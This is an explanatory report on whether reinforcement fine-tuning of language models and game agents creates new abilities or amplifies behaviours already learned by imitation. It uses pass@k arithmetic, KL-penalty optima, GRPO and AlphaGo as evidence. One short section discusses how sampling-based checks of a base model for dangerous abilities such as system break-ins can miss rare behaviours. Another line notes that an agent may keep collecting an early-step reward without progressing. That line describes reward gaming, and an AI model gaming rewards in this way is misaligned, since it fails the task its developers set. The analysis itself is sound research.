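# Whether reinforcement fine-tuning creates new abilities or only selects among behaviours learned by imitation

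## The question and what would count as a new ability

Many artificial agents learn in two stages. Engineers first train a program to imitate people by predicting what a person did or wrote next in recorded games, videos, robot demonstrations or text. The program then makes its own attempts at tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This second stage, called reinforcement fine-tuning, has brought large gains in games, mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether reward only makes an agent reliable at things it could already do occasionally, or can also give it strategies that it never learned by imitation.

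### From imitation to reward

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. An action may be a key press for a game agent, or the next token (a word or part of one) for a language model. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to build a policy from recorded behaviour. Training adjusts the network to make the actions of the demonstrator, the person or system in the recording, as probable as possible in the situations where they were taken. The result is the imitated policy, which is the agent before any training on rewards.

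A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that grades its outcome, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement fine-tuning generates rollouts from the current policy and raises the probability of the actions in those that scored well. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) applied both stages to the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They first trained a policy by behavioural cloning on about 70,000 hours of online video, then fine-tuned it with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

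Language models go through the same stages. Learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text is also behavioural cloning, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator, and researchers call the resulting policy the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clean example, because the engineers skipped the usual extra round of imitation on worked solutions and trained a base model directly with reward. The model produced 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final result with the known one, or ran the submitted code against tests, and gave reward for correctness and for the required format, but not for the reasoning in between. Training made answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American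 mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Training in which reward comes from an automatic check of the answer is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Both projects added a KL penalty to keep the agent's action probabilities close to those of a reference policy. Training maximises average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so a larger β keeps the agent closer to the reference. Baker and colleagues used the frozen imitated policy as the reference throughout. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty slowed the drift from the base model but did not limit how far the policy could eventually move.

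### Counting attempts

A rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that reward created new abilities or that it selected among existing ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a model whose accuracy doubles may have learned to solve new problems, or may have become more consistent on problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

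If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% at k = 1, about 63% at k = 100, and above 99.99% at k = 1,000. An agent that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore pass nearly every time if it gets enough attempts and only the best one counts.

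The exact value of p is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual remedy. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain at least one correct program. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Their model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. These averages cover problems of very different difficulty. On three examples in the paper, the chance of success per sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and 100 independent attempts would solve even the last of these about 39% of the time.

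The measure has two limits. First, the chance of getting a right answer by luck grows with k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand blind guesses include the right one about 63% of the time. Second, a run of failures never proves that an agent cannot do something. After n attempts without a success, the true p may still be as high as roughly 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024.

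For a language model, the second limit is more than statistical. The final layer gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict mathematical sense the base model can already produce nearly anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that claims about capability need a finite budget. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary without one, as the set of problems it can solve under unlimited resampling, but they measure it with 64 attempts. Failing all 64 is still compatible with a success rate near 5%.

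In this report, selection means making a behaviour more likely when the imitated policy already produces it within a stated number of attempts. Creation means making a behaviour reliable when the imitated policy does not produce it within a second, much larger number of attempts. If the two numbers are 100 and 10,000, a behaviour that typically appears once in 3,000 attempts falls between them, and whether it was selected or created remains open. The policy's effective support is the set of behaviours it produces often enough to appear in a feasible number of rollouts.

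### Three standards of novelty

Even with a fixed budget, people who ask whether an agent has learned something new may be comparing it with different things. Under a demonstrator standard, a behaviour is new if it is better than, or different from, anything the people in the recordings did. Under a sampling standard, it is new if the policy the agent first learned by imitation does not produce it in a stated number of attempts. Under a component standard, it is new only if the agent did not assemble it from skills it already had.

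Suppose a chess program learns by imitating club players who all blunder now and then, and its imitated policy finds a sound move 95% of the time. Reward training then removes the blunders. The program meets the demonstrator standard because it now plays better than any of its demonstrators. It fails the sampling standard because, if errors are independent, the imitated policy already played a forty-move game without a blunder about one time in eight (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). It also fails the component standard, since every move it plays was already familiar. If the imitated policy instead found sound moves only 80% of the time, it would play a clean game about once in 7,500 attempts. The same improvement would then meet the sampling standard at a budget of 100 attempts, but would still fail the component standard because the program plays only moves it already knew.

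The standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a language model's training text contained plenty of correct long division, but the model never learned to handle remainders and failed in every one of thousands of tries. If reward training then produced that skill, it would be new by the sampling and component standards but not by the demonstrator standard, because the people who wrote the text could all do it.

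*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation in which the same training can count as sharpening or as creating a new ability. A base model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7^5, or 0.168, enough for at least one success in eight attempts about three times in four. At the level of the step, training has only sharpened the model, meaning that it has concentrated probability on outputs that were already likely. At the level of the problem, Wang and colleagues count the result as a new capability, because they class any problem with a success rate below 0.023 as beyond the model, a threshold they derive from 128 failed attempts. Their arithmetic is correct,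 but the label depends heavily on the choice of 128. A problem with a success rate of 0.0024 yields at least one success about 27% of the time in 128 attempts and about 91% of the time in 1,000, so a tester who allowed 1,000 attempts would call the same change selection.

The component standard is hard to apply because the result depends on the size of the components. If they are as small as single tokens in a proof or key presses in Minecraft, nothing counts as new, and if they are as large as whole solutions, almost everything does. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests fixing the list of component skills in advance by splitting reference solutions from people or another model into steps, then testing whether the base model can carry out each step when given the intermediate results. If the model solves the whole problem but fails the tests of the steps, Qu advises questioning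 the list before drawing any conclusion about the model. Once the list is settled, one can ask about composition, which means joining separately learned skills into a procedure that the agent never imitated as a whole.

Work that borrows from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden shows how much this choice matters. She distinguished unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, exploration within a given set of rules, and changes to the rules themselves (*Universe of Thoughts*, 2025). *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37, a celebrated play by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploration because it was novel but within the rules of Go. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark with a similar three-way division, found that reward training brought substantial gains on harder versions of familiar problems, modest gains on problems that call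 for several strategies together, and negligible gains on problems that needed a different approach. Readers would draw opposite conclusions from these results depending on whether they count solving harder versions of familiar problems as a new ability or require a new approach. The results come from models of mid-2025 and may not hold for later ones.

### The two positions

The case for selection starts from the fact that training can reward only rollouts the policy itself produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this constraint is especially tight for language models. There are vastly more possible answers than moves open to a Go player, and pretraining steers the model towards the few that make sense. An answer very unlike those the base model tends to give is usually nonsense and gets no reward,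 so training pushes probability back towards what the base model already favoured. Their main evidence is that base models catch up with the reward-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Their claim is about current RLVR, which they contrast with Go and Atari agents that learned from scratch and kept improving with no explicit ceiling. They think that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment, might lift the limit for language models too.

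On the other side, *DeepSeek-R1* describes imitation of human reasoning as "inherently capped" by the examples people provide, and presents reward as a way to reach forms of reasoning that people would not use. This argument concerns the demonstrator standard, which a model could meet by selection alone, as the chess program did. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving at single steps can enable a model to solve whole problems it previously could not. Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement fine-tuning creates new abilities in agents that use tools, where the result of one search supplies the query for the next. On such tasks, they found that the reward-trained agent's advantage grew with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen it vanish.

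The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues concede that RLVR may add no new knowledge, so they give up the case for new abilities under the component standard. They still disagree with Yue and colleagues under the sampling standard, but the two groups used different tasks and budgets. One allowed 128 attempts on invented algebra, and the other allowed up to 1,024 on competition mathematics. Li and Liu think that calling a method "reinforcement learning" doesn't settle the question by itself. On their view, a reward that reweights ordinary samples selects among existing behaviours, while a reward coupled to search, tools or an informative environment can help a model reach behaviour that plain sampling would miss. Qu holds that the question can't be answered until someone measures the particular base model, both for complete solutions and for component skills.

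Part of this question is how rare a success can be before training fails to find it and build on it. That part is a matter of fact, so no definition will settle it.

### Checking a model before reward training

That fact matters for safety. Suppose a developer worries that reward training will leave a model able to break into computer systems. If reward training only selects among existing behaviours, the developer can run the base model many thousands of times on break-in exercises with an automatic check of success. The trained model is then unlikely to complete any exercise that the base model never completes. Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256 in roughly this way, as a proxy for the upper limit on mathematics problems. But if reward training creates new abilities, the base model's results set no such limit, and the developer has to keep testing during training.

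Even if reinforcement fine-tuning only selects among existing behaviours, the test can miss a rare one if it draws too few samples. DeepSeek's run used 512 rollouts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts would be expected to appear about five times in such a run, and if it earned reward, training would make it more common. A check of 1,000 samples would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention on the network's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Even a large number of samples from a single prompt can make a latent capability look absent.

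A clean result would also not show how often the trained model does things the base model did rarely. A break-in that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts before training and nine times in ten afterwards is a plain case of selection, but the developer would want to treat the two models very differently.

If reward training can combine components a model has already learned, sampling whole solutions is too narrow a check, because a model may be able to carry out every component of a dangerous procedure but never put them together. Qu's proposal to test the components separately would cover such cases, but only if someone guesses the right components. That is easier for a textbook problem with a known solution than for a strategy nobody has seen yet.

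## What the mathematics of reward training allows

An agent in reward training learns only from its own rollouts, so training can miss a success that is too rare. The threshold depends on how the update turns rollouts into changes in probability and on how many rollouts the developer can run.

### How a rollout changes the policy

Let y stand for a rollout, R(y) for its reward and π(y) for the probability that the current policy produces it. The average reward J is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible rollouts. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is

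∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

The term ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout y more probable. The formula averages these directions, weighting each by how often its rollout occurs and how well it scores. No program can run every possible rollout, so it draws N of them from the current policy and uses the estimate

(1/N) Σ (R(yᵢ) − b) ∇log π(yᵢ),

where b is a baseline, usually the average reward. Rollouts that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less. Because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its actions, the update raises every action in a successful rollout, including the useless ones. Useful actions pull ahead only because they turn up in successes more often.

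A behaviour that never occurs among the N rollouts has no term in the estimate, so it gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have scored. Its probability can rise a little when training lowers the probability of failures, because probabilities must add up to one, but most of the freed probability goes to alternatives that were already likely.

Rare behaviours would become more likely only slowly at first, even if a program could compute the full sum. In the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable score for success and one for failure, following the gradient raises the probability of success, p, at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². A success with probability 1% therefore gains probability almost 10,000 times as fast as one with probability 0.01%.

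DeepSeek's method of comparing each answer with its group's average, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), partly corrects for this slow start. It replaces the reward of each answer with an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 8 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the lone success. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal.

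At a success probability of 0.0001, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, which is about 0.16%, or one group in 625. Each of DeepSeek's training steps used 512 rollouts, or 32 such groups. If every question had been this hard for the model, about one step in twenty would have contained any success, and all 10,400 steps would have produced about 530 successes. That might be plenty if the successes shared a method, but far too few if each depended on a different one.

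### The optimum under a KL penalty

The update rule describes a single step. To see where training could end up, it helps to assume that nothing goes unsampled and to ask which policy would score best. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy q that maximises

Σ q(y) [R(y) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y))],

where p₀ is the reference policy. At the best q, shifting a sliver of probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total. This means that R(y) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) must have the same value for every rollout. Solving for q gives

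q(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of training is the reference policy with each rollout's probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β) and the whole then rescaled.

Suppose that the reference policy produces a certain behaviour with probability 0.0001, that this behaviour earns a reward of 1, that everything else earns 0, and that β is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,026. The behaviour's weight becomes 0.0001 × 22,026 ≈ 2.20, against 0.9999 for everything else, so its probability rises to 2.20/3.20, or about 69%. The penalty for moving that far is about 0.57, which is less than the 0.69 that the policy now earns on average. Other starting probabilities and penalties give very different results:

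| Probability under the reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

Both sides of the dispute can find support in this formula. A behaviour with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies that probability. But a behaviour that is practically absent can come to dominate, provided that it is sampled during training. The change can also look sudden. Li and Liu show that the logarithm of the odds between two behaviours shifts by the difference in their rewards divided by β, so a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once this shift exceeds its initial disadvantage. In the example, the disadvantage is 9.2 and the shift is 10. At β = 0.2, the shift would have been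 only 5, and the behaviour would have reached a probability of only 1.5%.

Putting DeepSeek's β of 0.001 directly into the formula gives a multiplier of exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. This figure is only a rough guide, because implementations differ in how they rescale rewards and spread the penalty over tokens. Still, a penalty this weak would hardly stop training from reinforcing any success the model had a realistic chance of sampling, so such a run is limited by the search for successes.

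When reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below one after rescaling. No correct answer becomes rarer at the optimum, and the correct answers keep their relative proportions. An ideally trained model would therefore match or beat its base model at pass@k for every k. Real models often do worse than their base models at large k, so the formula can't fully explain what training does.

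Because the optimum is only a reweighted version of the reference policy, some researchers have skipped reward training and tried to get similar gains by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution.

### Why "the same support" settles little

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The formula implies that reward training with a KL penalty cannot take a policy outside the support of its reference. This rules out almost nothing for a language model, because the softmax function in the final layer never returns an exact zero. A model that picked ten tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any particular ten-token answer with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so that answer is within the support even though no one would ever see it.

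By the same reasoning, if the model could be sampled without limit from its whole distribution, every problem whose answer it can write down would fall inside the capability boundary that Zhai and colleagues define, and no training could expand that boundary. They allowed 64 attempts on each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. The reward-trained agent solved five questions that the base agent did not, and failed one that the base agent solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of expansion.

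Effective support depends on the number of rollouts and on how the program draws them. DeepSeek's 5.3 million rollouts would probably have included any behaviour with a probability above about one in two million, if that behaviour had been possible on every question. In a test with 8,192 attempts at a single problem, the probability would have to be above about one in 2,700 for the same confidence.

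Sampling settings can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Many tests use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If a solution depends on even one discarded token, it will never appear in the test, however many attempts are made, although it could appear in training that samples from the full distribution.

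### The leash and its assumptions

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, base their case for selection on effective support, meaning the answers whose probability is above a cutoff ε. They argue that current RLVR mostly works with these answers. Like Yue and colleagues, they start from the fact that training can reward only what the policy samples. They add that training may progressively narrow exploration, so that correct but rare answers are sampled less often. They also note that developers commonly filter out questions on which every attempt failed, because these add instability and no useful signal. This filtering may further limit what training can achieve, since a new ability would have to appear on those questions.

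To test the idea, the researchers compared models before and after reward training, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. In one pair of models with 1.5 billion parameters, both solved 2,388 problems, only the starting model solved another 175, and only the reward-trained model solved another 48. Luck can determine whether a model solves a problem on which it rarely succeeds, but it should affect both models about equally, so it doesn't explain a ratio of nearly four to one.

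The optimum under a KL penalty doesn't explain the losses either, because no correct answer becomes rarer there. They have to come from something the formula leaves out. Wu and colleagues followed another run with a variant of GRPO and tested it on olympiad problems with 256 attempts each. After 30 steps, the model could solve 13 new problems but had lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. The model increasingly lost ways of reaching answers that it already had, whereas the balance should have improved if the missing solutions had only needed more training.

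One exception in their data is the task of finding a valid colouring of a network with 20 points. The starting model solved about 0% of these problems with one attempt and 2.3% with eight, while the reward-trained model solved 88% with one attempt. Wu and colleagues class this as expansion. But the starting model solved 90% of the same problems when it had 4,096 attempts, so under a budget of that size most of the gain counts as selection. This is a real case of the 0.0001 example, because a behaviour that almost never appeared in ordinary use became the usual one.

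The argument depends on how well the test detects solutions that training could reach. Wu and colleagues sampled with top-p at 95% and a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If one token has a probability of 99% and the only other token has 1%, this temperature lowers the second to about 0.05%, and top-p then discards it. The test may therefore have missed solutions that training could reach, although it used the same settings for both models.

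The starting models also differ from the base models in the simplest version of the argument. Several had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with rewards. They may have learned through this imitation much of what they would otherwise have had to learn through reward training. A small gain from a second round of reward training is therefore weak evidence about how much the first round, in DeepSeek-R1, achieved.

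### How much the base model must already cover

The leash argument treats a behaviour as either above or below a cutoff. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a measure for every possible cutoff. Take a comparison policy that does the task well, draw one of its responses, and ask whether the imitated policy is at least N times less likely to give that response. The coverage profile is the share of responses for which the answer is yes:

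Cov_N = P[π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N],

where π is the comparison policy and π̂ the imitated one. Despite the name, a low value is good. If the comparison policy uses two solutions equally often, and the imitated policy produces one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.0001, the ratios are 5 and 5,000. The profile is then 0.5 at N = 100 and zero at N = 10,000. With a hundred attempts the agent can count on only one of the solutions, and with some tens of thousands on both.

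Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The gap between its reward and the comparison policy's tracks the coverage profile up to constant factors. For GRPO training, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that the matter is less well understood. The theorem applies to picking the best of a fixed policy's samples, whereas reward training changes the policy between samples. Qu notes that *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also linked the base model's coverage to how much computation exploration requires.

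An agent can become a better imitator on average while its coverage gets worse, which makes it a worse starting point for reward training. The usual score for imitation is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrators' actions, and the corresponding measure of error is the KL divergence from the data. A small divergence guarantees some coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e), where e is about 2.718. But the divergence adds up over the tokens, so the bound becomes useless for long responses. With a divergence of 10 and N = 1,000, the bound is 1.7, although Cov_N is a share and can never exceed 1. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues saw the divergence fall steadily during imitation training while coverage got worse at some points.

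The paper's main results explain why imitation still tends to produce good coverage, under two strong assumptions. They assume that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and that the data already contain successful responses at a reasonable rate. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, for example, a model that covers the data well will also cover the correct responses, with an error about ten times as large. The second assumption excludes the hardest case in the dispute, a strategy that no demonstrator used. Calculating the coverage profile also requires the exact probabilities of the data distribution, which nobody knows for human text, so researchers use substitutes such as pass@k.

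### Reweighting and barriers

Li and Liu use the optimum under a KL penalty to distinguish elicitation from creation, which roughly match selection and creation as defined earlier. They rewrite the objective as a free energy, a physical quantity that balances energy against disorder. In reward training, the energy of a response is its negative reward. Imitation fits the same form if a response has low energy when demonstrators give it more often than the model does. Both kinds of training then amount to reweighting a reference policy.

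According to Li and Liu, the effect of reweighting depends on how readily the model produces a behaviour before training. Reweighting can make behaviours reliable if they are in basins, where the model produces them routinely, or in the tail, where they appear only with many attempts. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and they expect reweighting to fail on these unless search, tools or rewards for useful steps change how the agent generates its rollouts. The formula breaks down for behaviours with zero probability.

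The formula itself contains no barriers. A solution that needs eight steps with a probability of 0.1 each has the same overall probability as a single lucky guess at one in 100 million, and the optimum treats the two alike. But a developer can reward the first of the eight steps, whereas a single guess has no partial success to reward. Whether a barrier exists therefore depends as much on the route to the solution and the available feedback as on the base model.

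The account is also idealised. It describes the best policy for a fixed reference but gives little indication of whether training will reach it. Li and Liu present accessible support, their counterpart of effective support, as a diagnostic idea with no single agreed way to estimate it. They also class updates that stay close to the base model as reweighting, but KL divergence is an unreliable guide to how different an agent will seem. Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.0001 to 0.69 produces a divergence of only about 5.7 nats, yet it would make a very rare behaviour the agent's usual one.

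### Past the starting distribution

All these limits start from the base model's distribution. Training can produce behaviours that the base model would not produce in a feasible number of samples, because the policy changes as it learns, developers can reward parts of a solution, and the network uses the same parameters in different situations.

After each update, the next rollouts come from the new policy. Suppose an agent uses a certain opening once in 1,000 attempts, and follows that opening with a certain second step once in every 1,000 times it uses it. The two occur together once in a million attempts. If the opening earns some reward by itself and training raises its frequency to 90%, the combination appears about once in 1,100 attempts. A test of the original policy with 10,000 attempts would probably have missed the combination, but it would now appear regularly in training. This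 advantage disappears if the opening earns no reward until the second step succeeds.

With a fixed reference policy, such a sequence changes what training can find but not the optimum. Replacing the reference changes both. If training reaches the optimum and then restarts with the result as its new reference, the multipliers compound, so two rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. A behaviour that begins at 0.0001 rises to 1.5% after the first round and 69% after the second. DeepSeek replaced its reference every 400 steps, or 26 periods over 10,400 steps. Repeated updates move the region that the agent explores, but they can also shrink it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 gains and 175 losses also came from a recipe with periodic resets, so resetting the reference doesn't guarantee wider abilities.

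Rewarding intermediate steps does the most to reduce the number of attempts needed. If a solution has eight steps, each with a probability of 0.1 once the previous one is done, a complete success occurs once in 100 million attempts. With 5.3 million rollouts, the chance of seeing one is only about 5%. If each step earns its own reward, the agent completes the first step about once in ten attempts. Once training has made that step reliable, the second also succeeds about once in ten, and the same holds for each later step. The agent never has to wait for an event much rarer than one in ten. Baker and colleagues' rewards for successive items in Minecraft worked this way.

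The method needs someone who knows which steps lead to the goal. A person who writes down the eight steps has supplied much of the strategy, so an agent that completes them has learned to carry out a plan that came partly from the reward. The result can still be new by the sampling standard, but it is weaker evidence that the agent discovered the strategy by itself. If the steps are badly chosen, the agent may also keep collecting the reward for an early step and never risk the next one.

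Shared parameters can change behaviour in situations where the agent has never succeeded. If a policy were a table with a separate entry for every situation, a success in one row would leave the other rows untouched, and a question on which every rollout failed would never improve. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere. When an update reinforces response y to question x, the log-probability of another response y′ to another question x′ changes by approximately

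step size × advantage × [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)].

The bracket measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is positive, y′ becomes more likely even though the agent has never produced it, and if it is negative, y′ becomes less likely, whether or not y′ is correct. A negative bracket could explain why some solutions disappeared in Wu and colleagues' tests, though their comparisons do not isolate the cause.

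Qu observed the helpful version in a small experiment from a study that measures component skills separately from complete solutions. A one-billion-parameter model had learned two simple operations on strings of digits but had never seen them combined. Before reward training, it solved none of 150 held-out problems that required both, with 64 attempts at each. After GRPO training on other problems of the same kind, it solved about 48% of the held-out ones on a single attempt. Two other small models performed the separate operations just as well and had also solved none of the held-out problems, but they did not improve with the same training.

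Qu then found in the logs that the model that improved had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 samples on the held-out problems had about a 64% chance of containing no success. The zero score before training was thus compatible with the model already having a rare ability, and rewarding a handful of successes on some problems was enough to spread it to others.

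## Go and StarCraft agents that began from human games

Before language models, the best-known evidence that reward can take an agent beyond its human examples came from games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II that first learned to imitate people and later matched or beat some of the best players in the world. But these programs had help that language models usually lack during reward training. AlphaGo, the Go program, looked ahead before every move, and both programs learned by playing against versions of themselves. Their value as evidence about reward training therefore depends on how much of the improvement came from reward and how much from this help.

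### AlphaGo's reward-trained network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues began with behavioural cloning, training a network to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network.

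They then copied this network and trained the copy with a policy-gradient method. The copy played complete games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. After one day and about 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network did not look ahead.

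This stage of AlphaGo's training is the part of the project most like RLVR, because it started from an imitated policy, rewarded only the final result and used no search. The improvement was clear but modest. Winning 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating differences. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank.

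The paper compares the 85% win rate against Pachi with 11% for the best earlier network trained only by imitation, which makes the result look more dramatic. That earlier network had learned to imitate human play less well than AlphaGo's imitation-trained network. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo's imitation-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi without any search, while Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. Much of the difference between 11% and 85% therefore came from better imitation.

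By the sampling standard, beating the network trained with rewards was not a new ability either. The network trained by imitation still won up to one game in five against it. At a 20% chance per game, it would have about an 89% chance of winning at least one of ten games. Allowing repeated attempts is a generous test for a game player, because a player in a match can't replay a lost game and keep only the best result. An agent that wins four games in five is therefore much more useful than one that wins one in five.

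### Search with the imitated network

When AlphaGo played a match, it combined several networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have used the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability that a policy network gives to the move, T is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, N is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The search tries moves with a high P early, but as a move's N grows, Q comes to matter more than P. AlphaGo scored the position at the end of a continuation by averaging a value network's prediction of who would win with the result of a playout by a small, fast policy.

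Either the network trained by imitation or the one trained by reward could have supplied P. Silver and colleagues found that the program played better with the imitation-trained network, although this network lost more than 80% of its games against the reward-trained one. They presume that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reward training optimises for the single best one. A search needs to compare several good moves, and it takes much longer to try the others if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one. Other differences between the networks could also explain the result, but the result looks like an early case of reward training narrowing a policy, as researchers later found in reasoning models.

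Reward training through self-play helped AlphaGo evaluate positions, even though the policy network trained by imitation remained the better source of candidate moves. A value network trained on games played by the reward-trained policy worked better than one trained on games played by the imitation-trained policy.

The paper's tournament between variants of AlphaGo shows roughly how much each part contributed. The imitated network alone had a rating of 1,517. Adding search and quick playouts, but no value network, raised the rating by about 900 points to 2,416, far above the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the highest-rated rival program. Nothing in that version had learned from reward, because the fast policy used for the playouts also imitated human moves. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points to 2,890. These shares are not exact, since the value network would have added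 a different amount if it had been added first. Still, search with purely imitated components added nearly four times as much as reward training had added to the policy network.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row near the edge of the board. Professional commentators at first assumed this was a mistake, according to Envisioning's online glossary entry *Move 37*. A forum post called *What was so great about Move 37* describes how the move became shorthand for creative ideas that no human would consider. People who cite the move often imply that reinforcement learning has a "secret sauce" that imitation could never replicate.

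The move is usually said to have had a probability of one in ten thousand. Envisioning explains that this was the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. It is not a count from game records or the chance that AlphaGo as a whole would play it. In the published design, the network that supplied P was trained by imitation, and DeepMind describes the version that played Lee as similar in most respects. The figure is therefore probably the imitated policy's own probability for the move. If so, that policy would have had about a 63% chance of playing the move at least once in 10,000 visits to the position. If the larger budget is 10,000 attempts, the move is close to the border between selecting an existing behaviour and creating a new one.

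Human games can include several moves with a probability this low. Suppose that 200 of the 250 legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of 0.0001. Their combined probability is 2%, so human players would make one of them about three times in a game of 150 moves. Most of those moves would be errors. Move 37 was unusual because it was both rare and good, and the policy network estimated only how rare it was.

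The search could find the move because a low P delays a move without ruling it out. The published version of AlphaGo set c at 5. With P at 0.0001, the bonus for a move that the search has not yet tried is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. The bonus can eventually outweigh the lead of the more obvious moves, and the search then tries the rare one. If the resulting positions look good, Q rises and the move gets more simulations. Learning a rare move is harder with policy-gradient training, because the agent has to play the move in a real game and win, and the credit is then split equally among all of its roughly 75 moves.

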